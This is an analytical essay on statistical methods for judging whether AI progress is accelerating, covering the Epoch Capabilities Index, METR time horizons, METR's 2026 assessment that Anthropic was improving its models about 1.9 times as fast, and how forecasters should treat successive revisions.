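The evidence favoured an acceleration over a single straight line from 2023 on all three measures, the ECI, METR's time horizons and the maths index. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across the three. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast, so the 2024 change seems to have been both a jump and a steeper slope. However, several continuously steepening curves also did well on individual measures. The study is therefore strong evidence against an unchanged trend, but it provides little evidence on whether the new slope is steady or still rising. A forecaster's view on that still depends partly on their prior weights for the different curve shapes.

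The study also benefits from hindsight. Cross-validation protects against fitting a curve too closely to the data, but not against choosing which curves to test after seeing what happened. By 2026 it was clear that reasoning models had been important, but few forecasters in early 2024 would have thought to draw a separate line for them.

Scores on WeirdML followed a single straight line. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's strict limits on attempts and tools make it unlike the work that recent training has focused on. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to estimate the old slope well. In the power calculation, the 12-month difference falls from 1.9 standard errors to 1.3 when the old slope is estimated from 12 months of models instead of treated as known. WeirdML is therefore weak evidence that progress on this kind of work stayed steady.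 The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and Epoch AI cautions that other work may not have sped up as much.

None of this shows that the trend accelerated further in 2026. That question is separate from the one about 2024, and it includes the speed-up that METR reported for Anthropic's models.

### Whether acceleration depends on the scale

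Whether a trend appears to accelerate depends on the units of the vertical axis. Since 2024 the ECI has risen in roughly a straight line, while time horizons plotted in hours have curved steeply upwards. At 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, both represent the same progress.

Forecasters test for acceleration by plotting the time horizon on a logarithmic scale. If they measured ability directly in hours, the rise from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6 would count for more than all earlier progress in AI. The logarithmic scale is sensible, but nothing in the data proves that each doubling is an equal gain in ability. The spacing of ECI scores also depends on Epoch AI's choice of an S-shaped curve. A different curve could fit the same results about as well and space the models differently.

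The ECI and METR's horizons may also share a flaw, and if that is why they agree, they are not independent evidence of an acceleration. Both combine easier tests, which distinguish between older models, with harder ones, which distinguish between newer models. Harder tests often involve many steps, which magnifies small differences. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task 35% of the time. Raising the success rate per step to 95% adds only five points on a one-step task but raises success on the ten-step task to 60%. If the frontier moved from short tests to long ones in 2024, steady improvement could have looked like an acceleration on both measures. New benchmarks from that period also concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best.

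The ECI has some protection against this because Epoch AI estimates a separate steepness for each benchmark. A benchmark that spreads similar models far apart gets a steep curve, so a given difference in its scores counts as a smaller difference in capability. The correction works only if the benchmarks all follow the assumed S-shape and measure much the same ability. METR's formula has less protection because METR estimates a steepness for each model but not each task.

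One version of the objection fits the record badly. Models would appear to speed up while crossing the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 3 and 30 minutes. But progress should then have slowed once horizons passed 30 minutes, around the end of 2024. In METR's original data, as Epoch AI lists them, the horizon rose from 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which is a doubling every 3.9 months. The easy stretch can't explain why growth stayed fast beyond it. (A permanent change from less discriminating tasks to more discriminating ones still could.)

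Jaffe and Sherburn avoided the problem of changing tests by giving every model the same tasks, but their two measures still grew at very different rates. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose 19-fold, from 0.12 to 2.30, while the performance multiplier only tripled, from 0.37 to 1.14. This is probably because extra computing improves an expert's score only slowly after the first few hours, so a slightly better score can take an expert many more hours of computing to match. Whether AI progress in designing experiments has accelerated therefore depends partly on whether the forecaster cares about the computing saved or the quality of the final results.

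### When a flat curve makes progress look fast

The same problem can affect time horizons. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI responses to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work tasks from across the US economy. A response counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate of frontier models on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to just over 70%. This improvement was gradual, and the researchers estimate that failure rates take 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. Yet the length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months.

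The two results are compatible because success hardly depended on the length of the task. A task ten times as long lowered the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the odds) by only 0.27, compared with 1.08 in METR's data. At a 60% success rate, that is a fall of only about 6.6 percentage points. When the curve is this flat, a small upward shift moves the point where it crosses 60% a long way towards longer tasks. If the log-odds rise by δ a month, and a tenfold increase in task length lowers them by b, then

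doubling time = b × log₁₀ 2/δ

The published doubling time implies a δ of about 0.03. With b at 0.27, the formula gives a doubling time of 0.27 × 0.301/0.03, or 2.7 months. With b at 1.08, as in METR's data, the same improvement in success rates would give 10.8 months.

Mertens and colleagues point out that an almost flat curve could give an extremely short doubling time with almost no extra automation, so they prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. The choice of measure affects which kind of work seems to be improving fastest. For responses better than an average worker's, the doubling time is only 1.6 months, but failure rates take longer to halve, between 3.2 and 4.5 years.

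Errors in the workers' estimates of task length could make the curve look too flat. But Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's data, and they consider an error that large implausible. The difference in the kinds of task probably matters more. METR's tasks mostly have definite answers, while those in the Mertens study cover ordinary work, from management to healthcare, and came with all the information the model needed.

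This makes it risky to compare doubling times from different kinds of work. A forecaster who saw seven months for software and 2.7 months for office tasks could wrongly conclude that AI was improving much faster at office work. It is safer to compare doubling times for the same tasks over time. If the steepness of the curve stays constant, it affects the old and new growth rates by the same factor, so their ratio still shows whether progress sped up. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change in steepness between older and newer frontier models.

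### What survives a change of scale

Replacing hours with their logarithm, or with any other scale that rises whenever hours rise, does not change the order of the models or the date on which a model first passed a particular level. If someone predicted that no model would reach a 10-hour horizon before July, a 12-hour result in February refutes the prediction on every such scale, as long as the measurement is good enough.

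A sudden break in the trend also remains a break when the scale changes. Suppose the doubling time falls overnight from seven months to four when the horizon is one hour. Measured in hours, growth rises from 0.099 hours a month to 0.173, an increase of 75%. Measured in doublings, it rises from 0.143 a month to 0.25, which is also 75%. Any smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. A jump in level also remains a jump, although its size changes. The exception is when the scale itself bends at that point, which is why a possible flaw shared by the tests matters so much for the 2024 break.

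Whether a gradual rise in slope shows up depends on the scale. Steady doubling of a time horizon is a steepening curve in hours, a straight line in the logarithm of hours, and a flattening curve if the logarithm is taken again. A claim of gradual acceleration is therefore meaningful only for a named measure, and a forecaster who wants to know when AI will reach a given horizon should test for acceleration in the logarithm of that horizon. Epoch AI's earlier data had 17 record-setting models, too few to show whether the change in 2024 was sudden enough to appear on every smooth scale.

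## The 2026 estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed

The most prominent claim of a further acceleration in 2026 came in November, when METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. Anthropic had been looking for such a speed-up since it introduced Mythos Preview in the spring, and reported its findings in its system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models.

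Both METR and Anthropic rely on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the internal index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few results connect it to Epoch AI's public data, so points on the two indices are not equivalent.

To test for acceleration, Anthropic fits two connected straight lines to its scores over time and divides one slope by the other:

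slope ratio = points a year after the break/points a year before it

A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means progress is twice as fast. The units cancel, so it doesn't matter that AECI points have no meaning outside the index.

A recent break leaves very little data for the second line, which is a problem for the ratio. When Mythos Preview came out, Anthropic's frontier models up to Opus 4.6 had been gaining about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos was 5.8 points above their trend line. Suppose the earlier models were exactly on that trend line, and the second line runs from the break to Mythos. If the break was T years before Mythos, the ratio is 1 + 5.8/(13.6T).

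| Break before Mythos Preview | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.6 |
| 6 months | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 1.4 |

One model can therefore support almost any ratio. Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, was only about one point above the old line, which looks like a return to the trend. But it scored lower than Mythos, so it didn't count as a frontier model and didn't affect the ratio.

### From "not yet" to 1.9

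In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less sure in an unpublished version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the unpublished version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, 2026).

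The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, its estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5x, which is consistent with a doubling but doesn't establish one. METR (2026) also evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release and asked whether AI had already "dramatically accelerated" research at Anthropic. METR had ten working days of access and used five tasks. Tests like these can show what a model can do, but they are poor evidence of how fast a company is progressing, which depends on many models over time.

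Anthropic then reported a ratio of 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff examined internal data and held about 15 interviews between 12 August and 29 October. Considering other evidence as well as the benchmarks, most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

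### What the unreleased models added

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says it got 1.9 instead of 1.7 because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026.

The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the interval. The new models matter more for deciding whether Anthropic had a one-off jump at Mythos or a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz thinks a one-off jump could fit the public models alone, but not the public and internal models together. To show why, the table uses the old slope of 13.6 points a year and lists the points gained since October 2025 under each explanation.

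| Explanation | By April 2026 | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace, plus a jump of 5.8 points at Mythos | 12.6 | 19.4 |
| 1.9 times the old pace throughout | 12.9 | 25.8 |

The two explanations predict nearly the same score for April, when Mythos came out, but their predictions for October differ by more than six points. The only models new enough to show which explanation fits better were ones the public couldn't use.

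A trend drawn from public models reflects both the pace of progress and any change in how long the company waits to release them. If every model comes out two months after staff get it, the trend shifts two months later but keeps its slope. If the delay instead grows from one month to three over a year in which internal progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace, the same gain takes 14 months to appear in public, and the public trend shows only 1.6 times the old pace. When companies are holding back their best models, a steady public trend gives outside forecasters weaker evidence that the pace of progress hasn't changed.

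Combining released and unreleased models in one fit creates the opposite risk. METR knew when each unreleased model became available to most Anthropic employees. If a fit uses those dates for unreleased models and public release dates for the rest, the newest points shift earlier and the slope looks too steep, so all the models need the same kind of date.

The scores for the unreleased models also come from Anthropic. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to try those models itself.

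### How much weight the ratio deserves

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa writes that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the ratio was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

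A forecaster can combine the two sources of uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, where errors in a ratio are roughly symmetrical. The published interval implies a standard error of ln(2.8/1.5)/3.92, or 0.16. Treating the range of 1.1 to 2.9 as another 95% interval gives a second standard error of 0.25. The combined error is √(0.16² + 0.25²) = 0.29, which gives a 95% interval of 1.1 to 3.4 around 1.9. This interval is a little wider than the range METR said would not surprise it.

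The wider interval makes the update noticeably smaller. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Suppose a forecaster started at 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.25 on the logarithmic scale. The published interval would raise that estimate to about 1.7, and the wider one would raise it to about 1.5. The forecaster should now expect a substantial acceleration in either case, but has little reason to raise the estimate to 2 without trusting METR's unpublished evidence.

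Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and METR states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too.

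An outsider therefore has to treat "about twice" as the opinion of well-informed people who could see more than they could publish. It deserves some weight, though less than it would if the data had been published with it. It also shouldn't count as a second measurement alongside the 1.9, because it was partly based on the same AECI scores. The 1.97 from the August report probably shares evidence with both.

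### How a slow baseline inflates the ratio

METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speedup look larger. If Anthropic's measured pace before October 2025 was only 80% of its normal pace, a 1.9-fold speedup means it has since been moving at 1.9 × 0.8, or about 1.5 times its normal pace.

An error in the level around the break does even more damage, because it affects both slopes. At 13.6 points a year, Anthropic would have gained 21.5 points in the 19 months from March 2024 to October 2025. At 1.9 times that pace, it gained 25.8 in the following year. Now suppose the company's models in October 2025 were really 2 points better than their scores, perhaps because the benchmarks missed some of what they could do. The gain before the break becomes 23.5 points and the gain after it becomes 23.8:

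earlier slope = 23.5 × 12/19 = 14.9 points a year

later slope = 23.8 points a year

slope ratio = 23.8/14.9 = 1.6

A mistake worth less than two months of the old progress has removed a third of the apparent acceleration. (The calculation draws each line through its end points. A regression would spread the effect over more models.)

The restriction to well-specified tasks could make the estimate too high or too low. METR thinks the acceleration may have been overstated because the AECI concentrates on work that is easy to check. But METR has also seen AECI growth understate growth in real-world effects, and some growth rates appeared to have risen again recently.

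### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The slope ratio measures how much faster the scores rose, whatever the cause. METR separately judged that AI had caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%, and stressed that this was very uncertain. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, then without AI it would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace.

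This share describes October 2026, while the 1.9 is an average over the preceding year. METR believes other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. The share is therefore not evidence that AI produced 80% of the year's extra progress.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. That leaves other inputs, such as more researchers and more computing for experiments. One researcher at Anthropic told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Naam cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding makes 80% look high, but it doesn't contradict METR's conclusion about training compute, because spending also pays for staff and experiments.

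In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence because people put little effort into them and because a faster researcher doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

Thomas Kwa tried to estimate the effect from output instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if each line of code is as good as it used to be, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. If AI writes longer code for the same job, the eightfold increase overstates how much more work was done.

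### Cotra's reading

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger boost to individual researchers.

Progress comes partly from using more computing to train models and partly from better algorithms. If computing supplied a third of the old progress and hasn't sped up, then for overall progress to double, the contribution from algorithms has to rise from two-thirds of the old pace to five-thirds, a factor of 2.5. If computing supplied half, the factor is 3. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

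Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally and uses a Cobb–Douglas function, which raises each input to a power, here one half, and multiplies the results. Doubling the output through labour alone takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more work. Cotra therefore estimates roughly a tenfold boost to labour today, which she calls very uncertain. Her estimate depends heavily on the power of one half. To make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, labour would have to rise 3.7-fold with a power of 0.7, but 21-fold with a power of 0.3. Cotra notes that her figure is close to the twelvefold boost in the staff polls, but the polls are too imprecise to confirm it.

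Cotra also concludes that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply at each level of capability. Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. To meet the threshold, as Cotra describes it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI.

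The baseline is the weak point because METR compared recent progress with the average rate between March 2024 and October 2025, while the threshold refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much. Based only on the benchmark evidence and the wider error calculated above, the chance that the ratio exceeds two is about 43%. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, the chance falls to about 21%. But AI was already helping somewhat in 2025, so an earlier baseline might have been slower. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, so her post is an interpretation of METR's result, not a second finding.

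A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is more cautious on a related question. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. It could compound because better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI sooner. Whether this loop leads to runaway acceleration depends on how much progress each further doubling of the pace requires.

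Suppose the pace is now twice the old one and doubles again after every stretch of as much progress as used to take two years. The first doubling takes 12 months, the next 6, and the next 3, so infinitely many fit into two years. If each doubling instead needs twice as much progress as the last, every one takes 12 months. If the requirement grows faster than that, each doubling takes longer than the one before. A single slope ratio fits all three cases because it measures only one change of pace. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

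### Naam's objection and OpenAI's figures

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but attributes much of the change to the company catching up with the frontier. He mainly objects to treating benchmark progress as progress on real work. He points out that the tasks AI completes reliably inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than benchmark-based horizons, and argues that this gap is growing.

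OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks look like rapid or slow progress depending on the level of reliability. The table adds time horizons, calculated by drawing METR's success curve through the two published rates for each month. The calculation treats tasks in the two length ranges as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
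|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles in about five months, fairly close to the pace on METR's benchmarks. The 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. The curve has flattened because the agents' odds of success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. The 80% figures are rough, since they extend the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. Still, they show how Naam can find very slow growth at 80% success in a period when the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled.

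Most of this is compatible with METR's estimate of 1.9. The gap between benchmarks and real work is a difference in level, and a constant gap doesn't affect a slope ratio. The table also compares only March and October 2026, so it has no slope from before October 2025 to compare with the recent one and can't show whether OpenAI accelerated, let alone whether Anthropic did.

The data are harder to reconcile with researchers working ten times as fast. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and setting up and checking its attempt takes 15 minutes. When the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. The average human time is then 0.25 + 0.54 × 3 = 1.87 hours, a 1.6-fold speed-up. A second attempt would raise this to 2.4 if it were independent of the first, but repeated runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. A tenfold speed-up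 with one attempt would require the agent to fail less than 2% of the time.

In Cotra's model, a 1.6-fold labour boost makes algorithms improve about 1.3 times as fast. If a third of the old progress came from computing, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. That is well below METR's estimate and within the range Greenblatt had expected.

Either Anthropic's agents help much more than these success rates suggest, or something other than AI explains more of its acceleration than METR thinks. The first is quite possible. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant and can correct it midway, so a run that would otherwise have failed may still save hours of work. They also try ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to implement. This gain doesn't appear in the time spent on any one task. And Anthropic's best internal models may be better than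 the agents OpenAI measured.

Success rates on Anthropic's own research tasks since before October 2025 would help decide between the two explanations. McCandlish has promised a report with the company's own analysis of its speed.

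## When revisions keep going in the same direction

Most estimates of AI progress that changed in 2026 moved toward faster progress. METR's doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131, the UK AI Security Institute's figure for cyber tasks went from 8 months to 4.7, and Anthropic's slope ratio went from 1.7 in its own system card to 1.9 in METR's assessment. Assuming that forecasters are always behind, and adjusting the next estimate toward faster progress in advance, is right only if the information available at the time of each estimate already pointed to the next change.

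### Why the next revision should average zero

A forecaster's mean today should equal the average of the means she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. If g is the growth rate and D is the data that will arrive tomorrow, then

E[g] = E[E[g | D]]

The inner expectation is tomorrow's mean, which depends on D, and the outer one averages that mean over every possible D. Tomorrow's mean is the sum of g × P(g | D) over all possible rates g. Multiplying it by P(D) turns each term into g times the joint probability of g and D. Summing over every D then leaves g × P(g) for each rate, and these terms add up to today's mean. This is the law of iterated expectations. It implies that a forecaster who expects to raise her estimate next month already has a reason to raise it now.

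For example, a forecaster might assign a 70% chance to 2 doublings a year and a 30% chance to 3. An evaluation due next month has an 80% chance of giving a "fast" result if the rate is 3 and a 20% chance if it is 2.

| | Chance | Probability that the rate is 3 | Mean rate | Median rate | 12/mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result | | 30% | 2.30 | 2 | 5.22 months |
| After a fast result | 38% | 63% | 2.63 | 3 | 4.56 months |
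| After a slow result | 62% | 10% | 2.10 | 2 | 5.72 months |
| Average after the result | | 30% | 2.30 | 2.38 | 5.28 months |

The mean follows the rule exactly, because the rule requires the average revision to be zero, counting falls as negative. The forecaster is more likely to lower her estimate than to raise it, but the possible rise is larger (0.33 against 0.20), so the revisions average to zero.

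The median doesn't follow the rule. In this example it can only stay at 2 or go up to 3, so a consistent forecaster expects it to rise. Timeline forecasters usually publish medians, so a predictable drift in their dates doesn't prove they made a mistake.

Doubling times also break the rule slightly when a forecaster calculates them from the mean growth rate, because 12/g is a curve and not a straight line. The last column drifts upward, from 5.22 months to 5.28. The conversion therefore can't explain why published doubling times keep getting *shorter*. (The mean of the doubling time itself, 5.4 months here, does follow the rule, but it is a different number from 12 divided by the mean rate.)

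The rule also requires successive estimates to be of the same quantity. Estimates of the growth rate during 2026 should not drift predictably, but estimates of the growth rate over the past year can, because the period they cover changes every month.

### Corrections that everyone can see coming

The rule applies to a forecaster's beliefs, not to published measurements. METR used a fixed procedure to estimate a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, and it can publish that figure while warning that the procedure may give estimates that are too high. The figure may contain what Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, call noise, which a later revision will remove.

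A forecaster who uses the 12-hour time horizon has to account for the corrections she expects. Most of the known modelling corrections would lower it. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that a better analysis will cut it by 30%, a 10% chance that one will raise it by 15%, and a 30% chance of no change. In doublings, those changes are −0.51, +0.20 and 0, and their weighted average is −0.29. Her central estimate should therefore already be 9.8 hours, since keeping it at 12 while saying it will probably come down would be inconsistent.

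### How to test a record of revisions

Economists have tested official and professional forecasts this way for decades. The simplest test is whether each revision to a forecast of the same event, such as inflation in a particular year, predicts the next revision. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) examined about 1,200 such revisions from 1978 to 1982. Forecasters absorbed news slowly, in a pattern that suggested they disliked large, sudden changes. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. The correlation between successive revisions would have been zero if the forecasters had used all the information in their past forecasts, but it was positive in 50 of the 51 tests.

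This test needs a lot of data. With five pairs of successive revisions, the correlation would have to be above 0.88 to pass the usual threshold for significance. No public series of AI doubling times has even five pairs, so nobody can yet run the test properly on a single evaluator's revisions.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compare revisions with the errors that remain after them:

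outcome − forecast = c + β × (forecast − previous forecast) + chance error

If forecasters react fully to news, β is zero. A positive β means that when they raise a forecast, they don't raise it far enough. In a 2010 version of the paper, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated β at 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50, for the average US inflation forecast since 1969. If β were the same for AI forecasts and the average forecast of the growth rate had just risen from 2.0 to 2.4, the best guess for the outcome would be 2.4 + 1.23 × 0.4, or about 2.9, so the forecasters would have moved only 45% of the way there.

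An average forecast can keep moving in the same direction even when every forecaster in it is careful. Suppose the true rate rises from 2 to 3, and each forecaster sees a different noisy reading of it and sensibly gives each new reading 45% of the weight. The noise cancels out across the group, so the average forecast goes to 2.45, then 2.70, then 2.83. Anyone watching the average can therefore predict its next rise, even though no single forecaster can predict her own.

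This explanation probably fits AI less well than inflation. AI forecasters mostly read the same few charts, so they share the same measurement errors, and those don't cancel out.

Another explanation is reputation. Forecasters who want to appear consistent to clients will split a large revision into several small ones, and Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that this produces the same equation. They doubt that reputation is the main cause, because they found similar results for consumers and for expectations inferred from financial markets, where there are no clients to reassure. They also found that the slowness nearly disappeared in forecasts made just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when nobody could miss the news. A β estimated in calm years is therefore a poor guide to how people react to a startling AI model.

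Economists still disagree about whether individual forecasters overreact or underreact to news. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) applied the same test and found that individuals typically overreact while the average forecast underreacts. Jeff Fuhrer found that individuals underreact too.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people updated too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. One model's horizon on a nearly exhausted test is weak evidence, while a year of results from many models and tests is much stronger. If AI forecasters behave the same way, they could overreact to each release and still update too little over the year.

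### When beliefs move too much

Changing a forecast too often is a different problem from changing it too slowly, and the correlation between revisions may not reveal it. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, start from the idea that someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be learning something. For a probability p, they measure uncertainty as p(1 − p) and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. If the forecaster updates correctly, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

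Their example uses two coin tosses. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability goes to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16.

Now suppose that a forecaster's probability of a one-month time horizon by the end of 2027 goes from 20% to 44%, then 25%, 50% and 30%. Her movement is 0.058 + 0.036 + 0.063 + 0.040, or about 0.20. A question that starts at 20% should produce 0.16 on average by the time it resolves, and this one is still open. That is a warning sign, but by Augenblick and Rabin's bound, a single question starting at 20% would need a movement of about 2.2 before anyone could reject sound updating with 95% confidence. The test becomes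 useful with many questions. Across nearly 300 geopolitical events and more than 3,000 forecasters, Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified.

A version of the test also works for growth rates, where the expected squared revision of the mean equals the expected fall in the variance. In the earlier example, a reading with a standard error of 0.60 reduced the standard deviation of the growth rate from 0.40 to 0.33. The variance fell by 0.049, so a typical revision should have been √0.049, or 0.22 doublings a year. The actual revision, from 1.71 to 2.11, was nearly twice that. If a forecaster's revisions are usually twice the expected size, their published intervals have been too narrow.

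The test can't be run without those intervals. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of central estimates, however wildly it moves, could have come from a forecaster who updated correctly, if the possible outcomes were spread widely enough.

### Runs that need no explanation

If rises and falls are equally likely, two revisions go in the same direction half the time by chance, and three do so a quarter of the time. Among six unrelated series with three revisions each, there is an 82% chance that at least one is revised in the same direction every time, and people will write about that one.

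A good prior can also produce a long run of revisions in the same direction. Take the prior from earlier, 1.71 doublings a year with a standard deviation of 0.40, and suppose the true rate is 2.3. That is 1.5 standard deviations above the centre, which is unlucky but not extraordinary. If four independent readings each come out at 2.3 with a standard error of 0.60, the central estimate rises from 1.71 to 1.89, 1.99, 2.05 and 2.09. All four upward revisions are correct. The forecaster could not have predicted them, because when she started, the true rate was just as likely to be below 1.71 as above it.

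This kind of bad luck averages out across many unrelated forecasts, but estimates of AI progress are related. Someone who underestimated reasoning models in 2024 would since have had to raise their forecasts repeatedly for METR's time horizons, the ECI and cyber tasks, all because of the same mistake.

A run of revisions in the same direction can even be the most likely outcome. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. His chances rise a little each day he avoids one, and would fall to zero immediately if he made one. A forecaster who sees a 10% chance each quarter that AI progress will stall is in the same position. She starts with a 66% chance that the trend will last the year, so the most likely result is that she revises it upward four times in a row, to 73%, 81%, 90% and 100%, as the quarters pass without a stall.

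### A trend line with too long a memory

Some runs of revisions in the same direction come from a fault in the method. The most common fault is fitting one straight line to all past data and treating its slope as the current pace.

Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months for four years, and then every four months. Models come out at regular intervals and there is no noise at all. The slope of a line through the full history is a weighted average of the two growth rates. If p is the share of the history that falls after the change, the weight on the new rate is

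p²(3 − 2p)

After six months, p is 6/54, or 0.11, and the new rate gets only 3% of the weight. The table compares a line fitted to the full history with one fitted to the latest 12 months.

| Months since the change | Doubling time, all history | Doubling time, last 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| 12 | 6.5 months | 4.0 months |
| 18 | 6.2 months | 4.0 months |
| 24 | 5.9 months | 4.0 months |

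These revisions are systematic, because anyone who has seen 6.8, 6.5 and 6.2 can guess the next figure. The estimate from the full-history line would take eight years from the change to fall to 4.5 months.

The size of the revisions is also a clue to their cause. In the previous example, where the prior was sound and the true rate was constant, each revision was smaller than the one before (0.18, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 doublings a year). Here they grow at first, from 0.04 to 0.09 and then 0.10, because each new model adds to the evidence that the line is the wrong shape. Real data would be noisier, so the problem is easier to see in the errors around the line, because the newest models will keep landing above it.

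The usual 95% interval for the doubling time does not show that the pace has changed, because its calculation assumes a constant pace. With a frontier model every two months and a scatter of 0.6 doublings, a line fitted to the full history after 24 months gives an interval of about 5.6 to 6.2 months, which excludes the true value by a wide margin.

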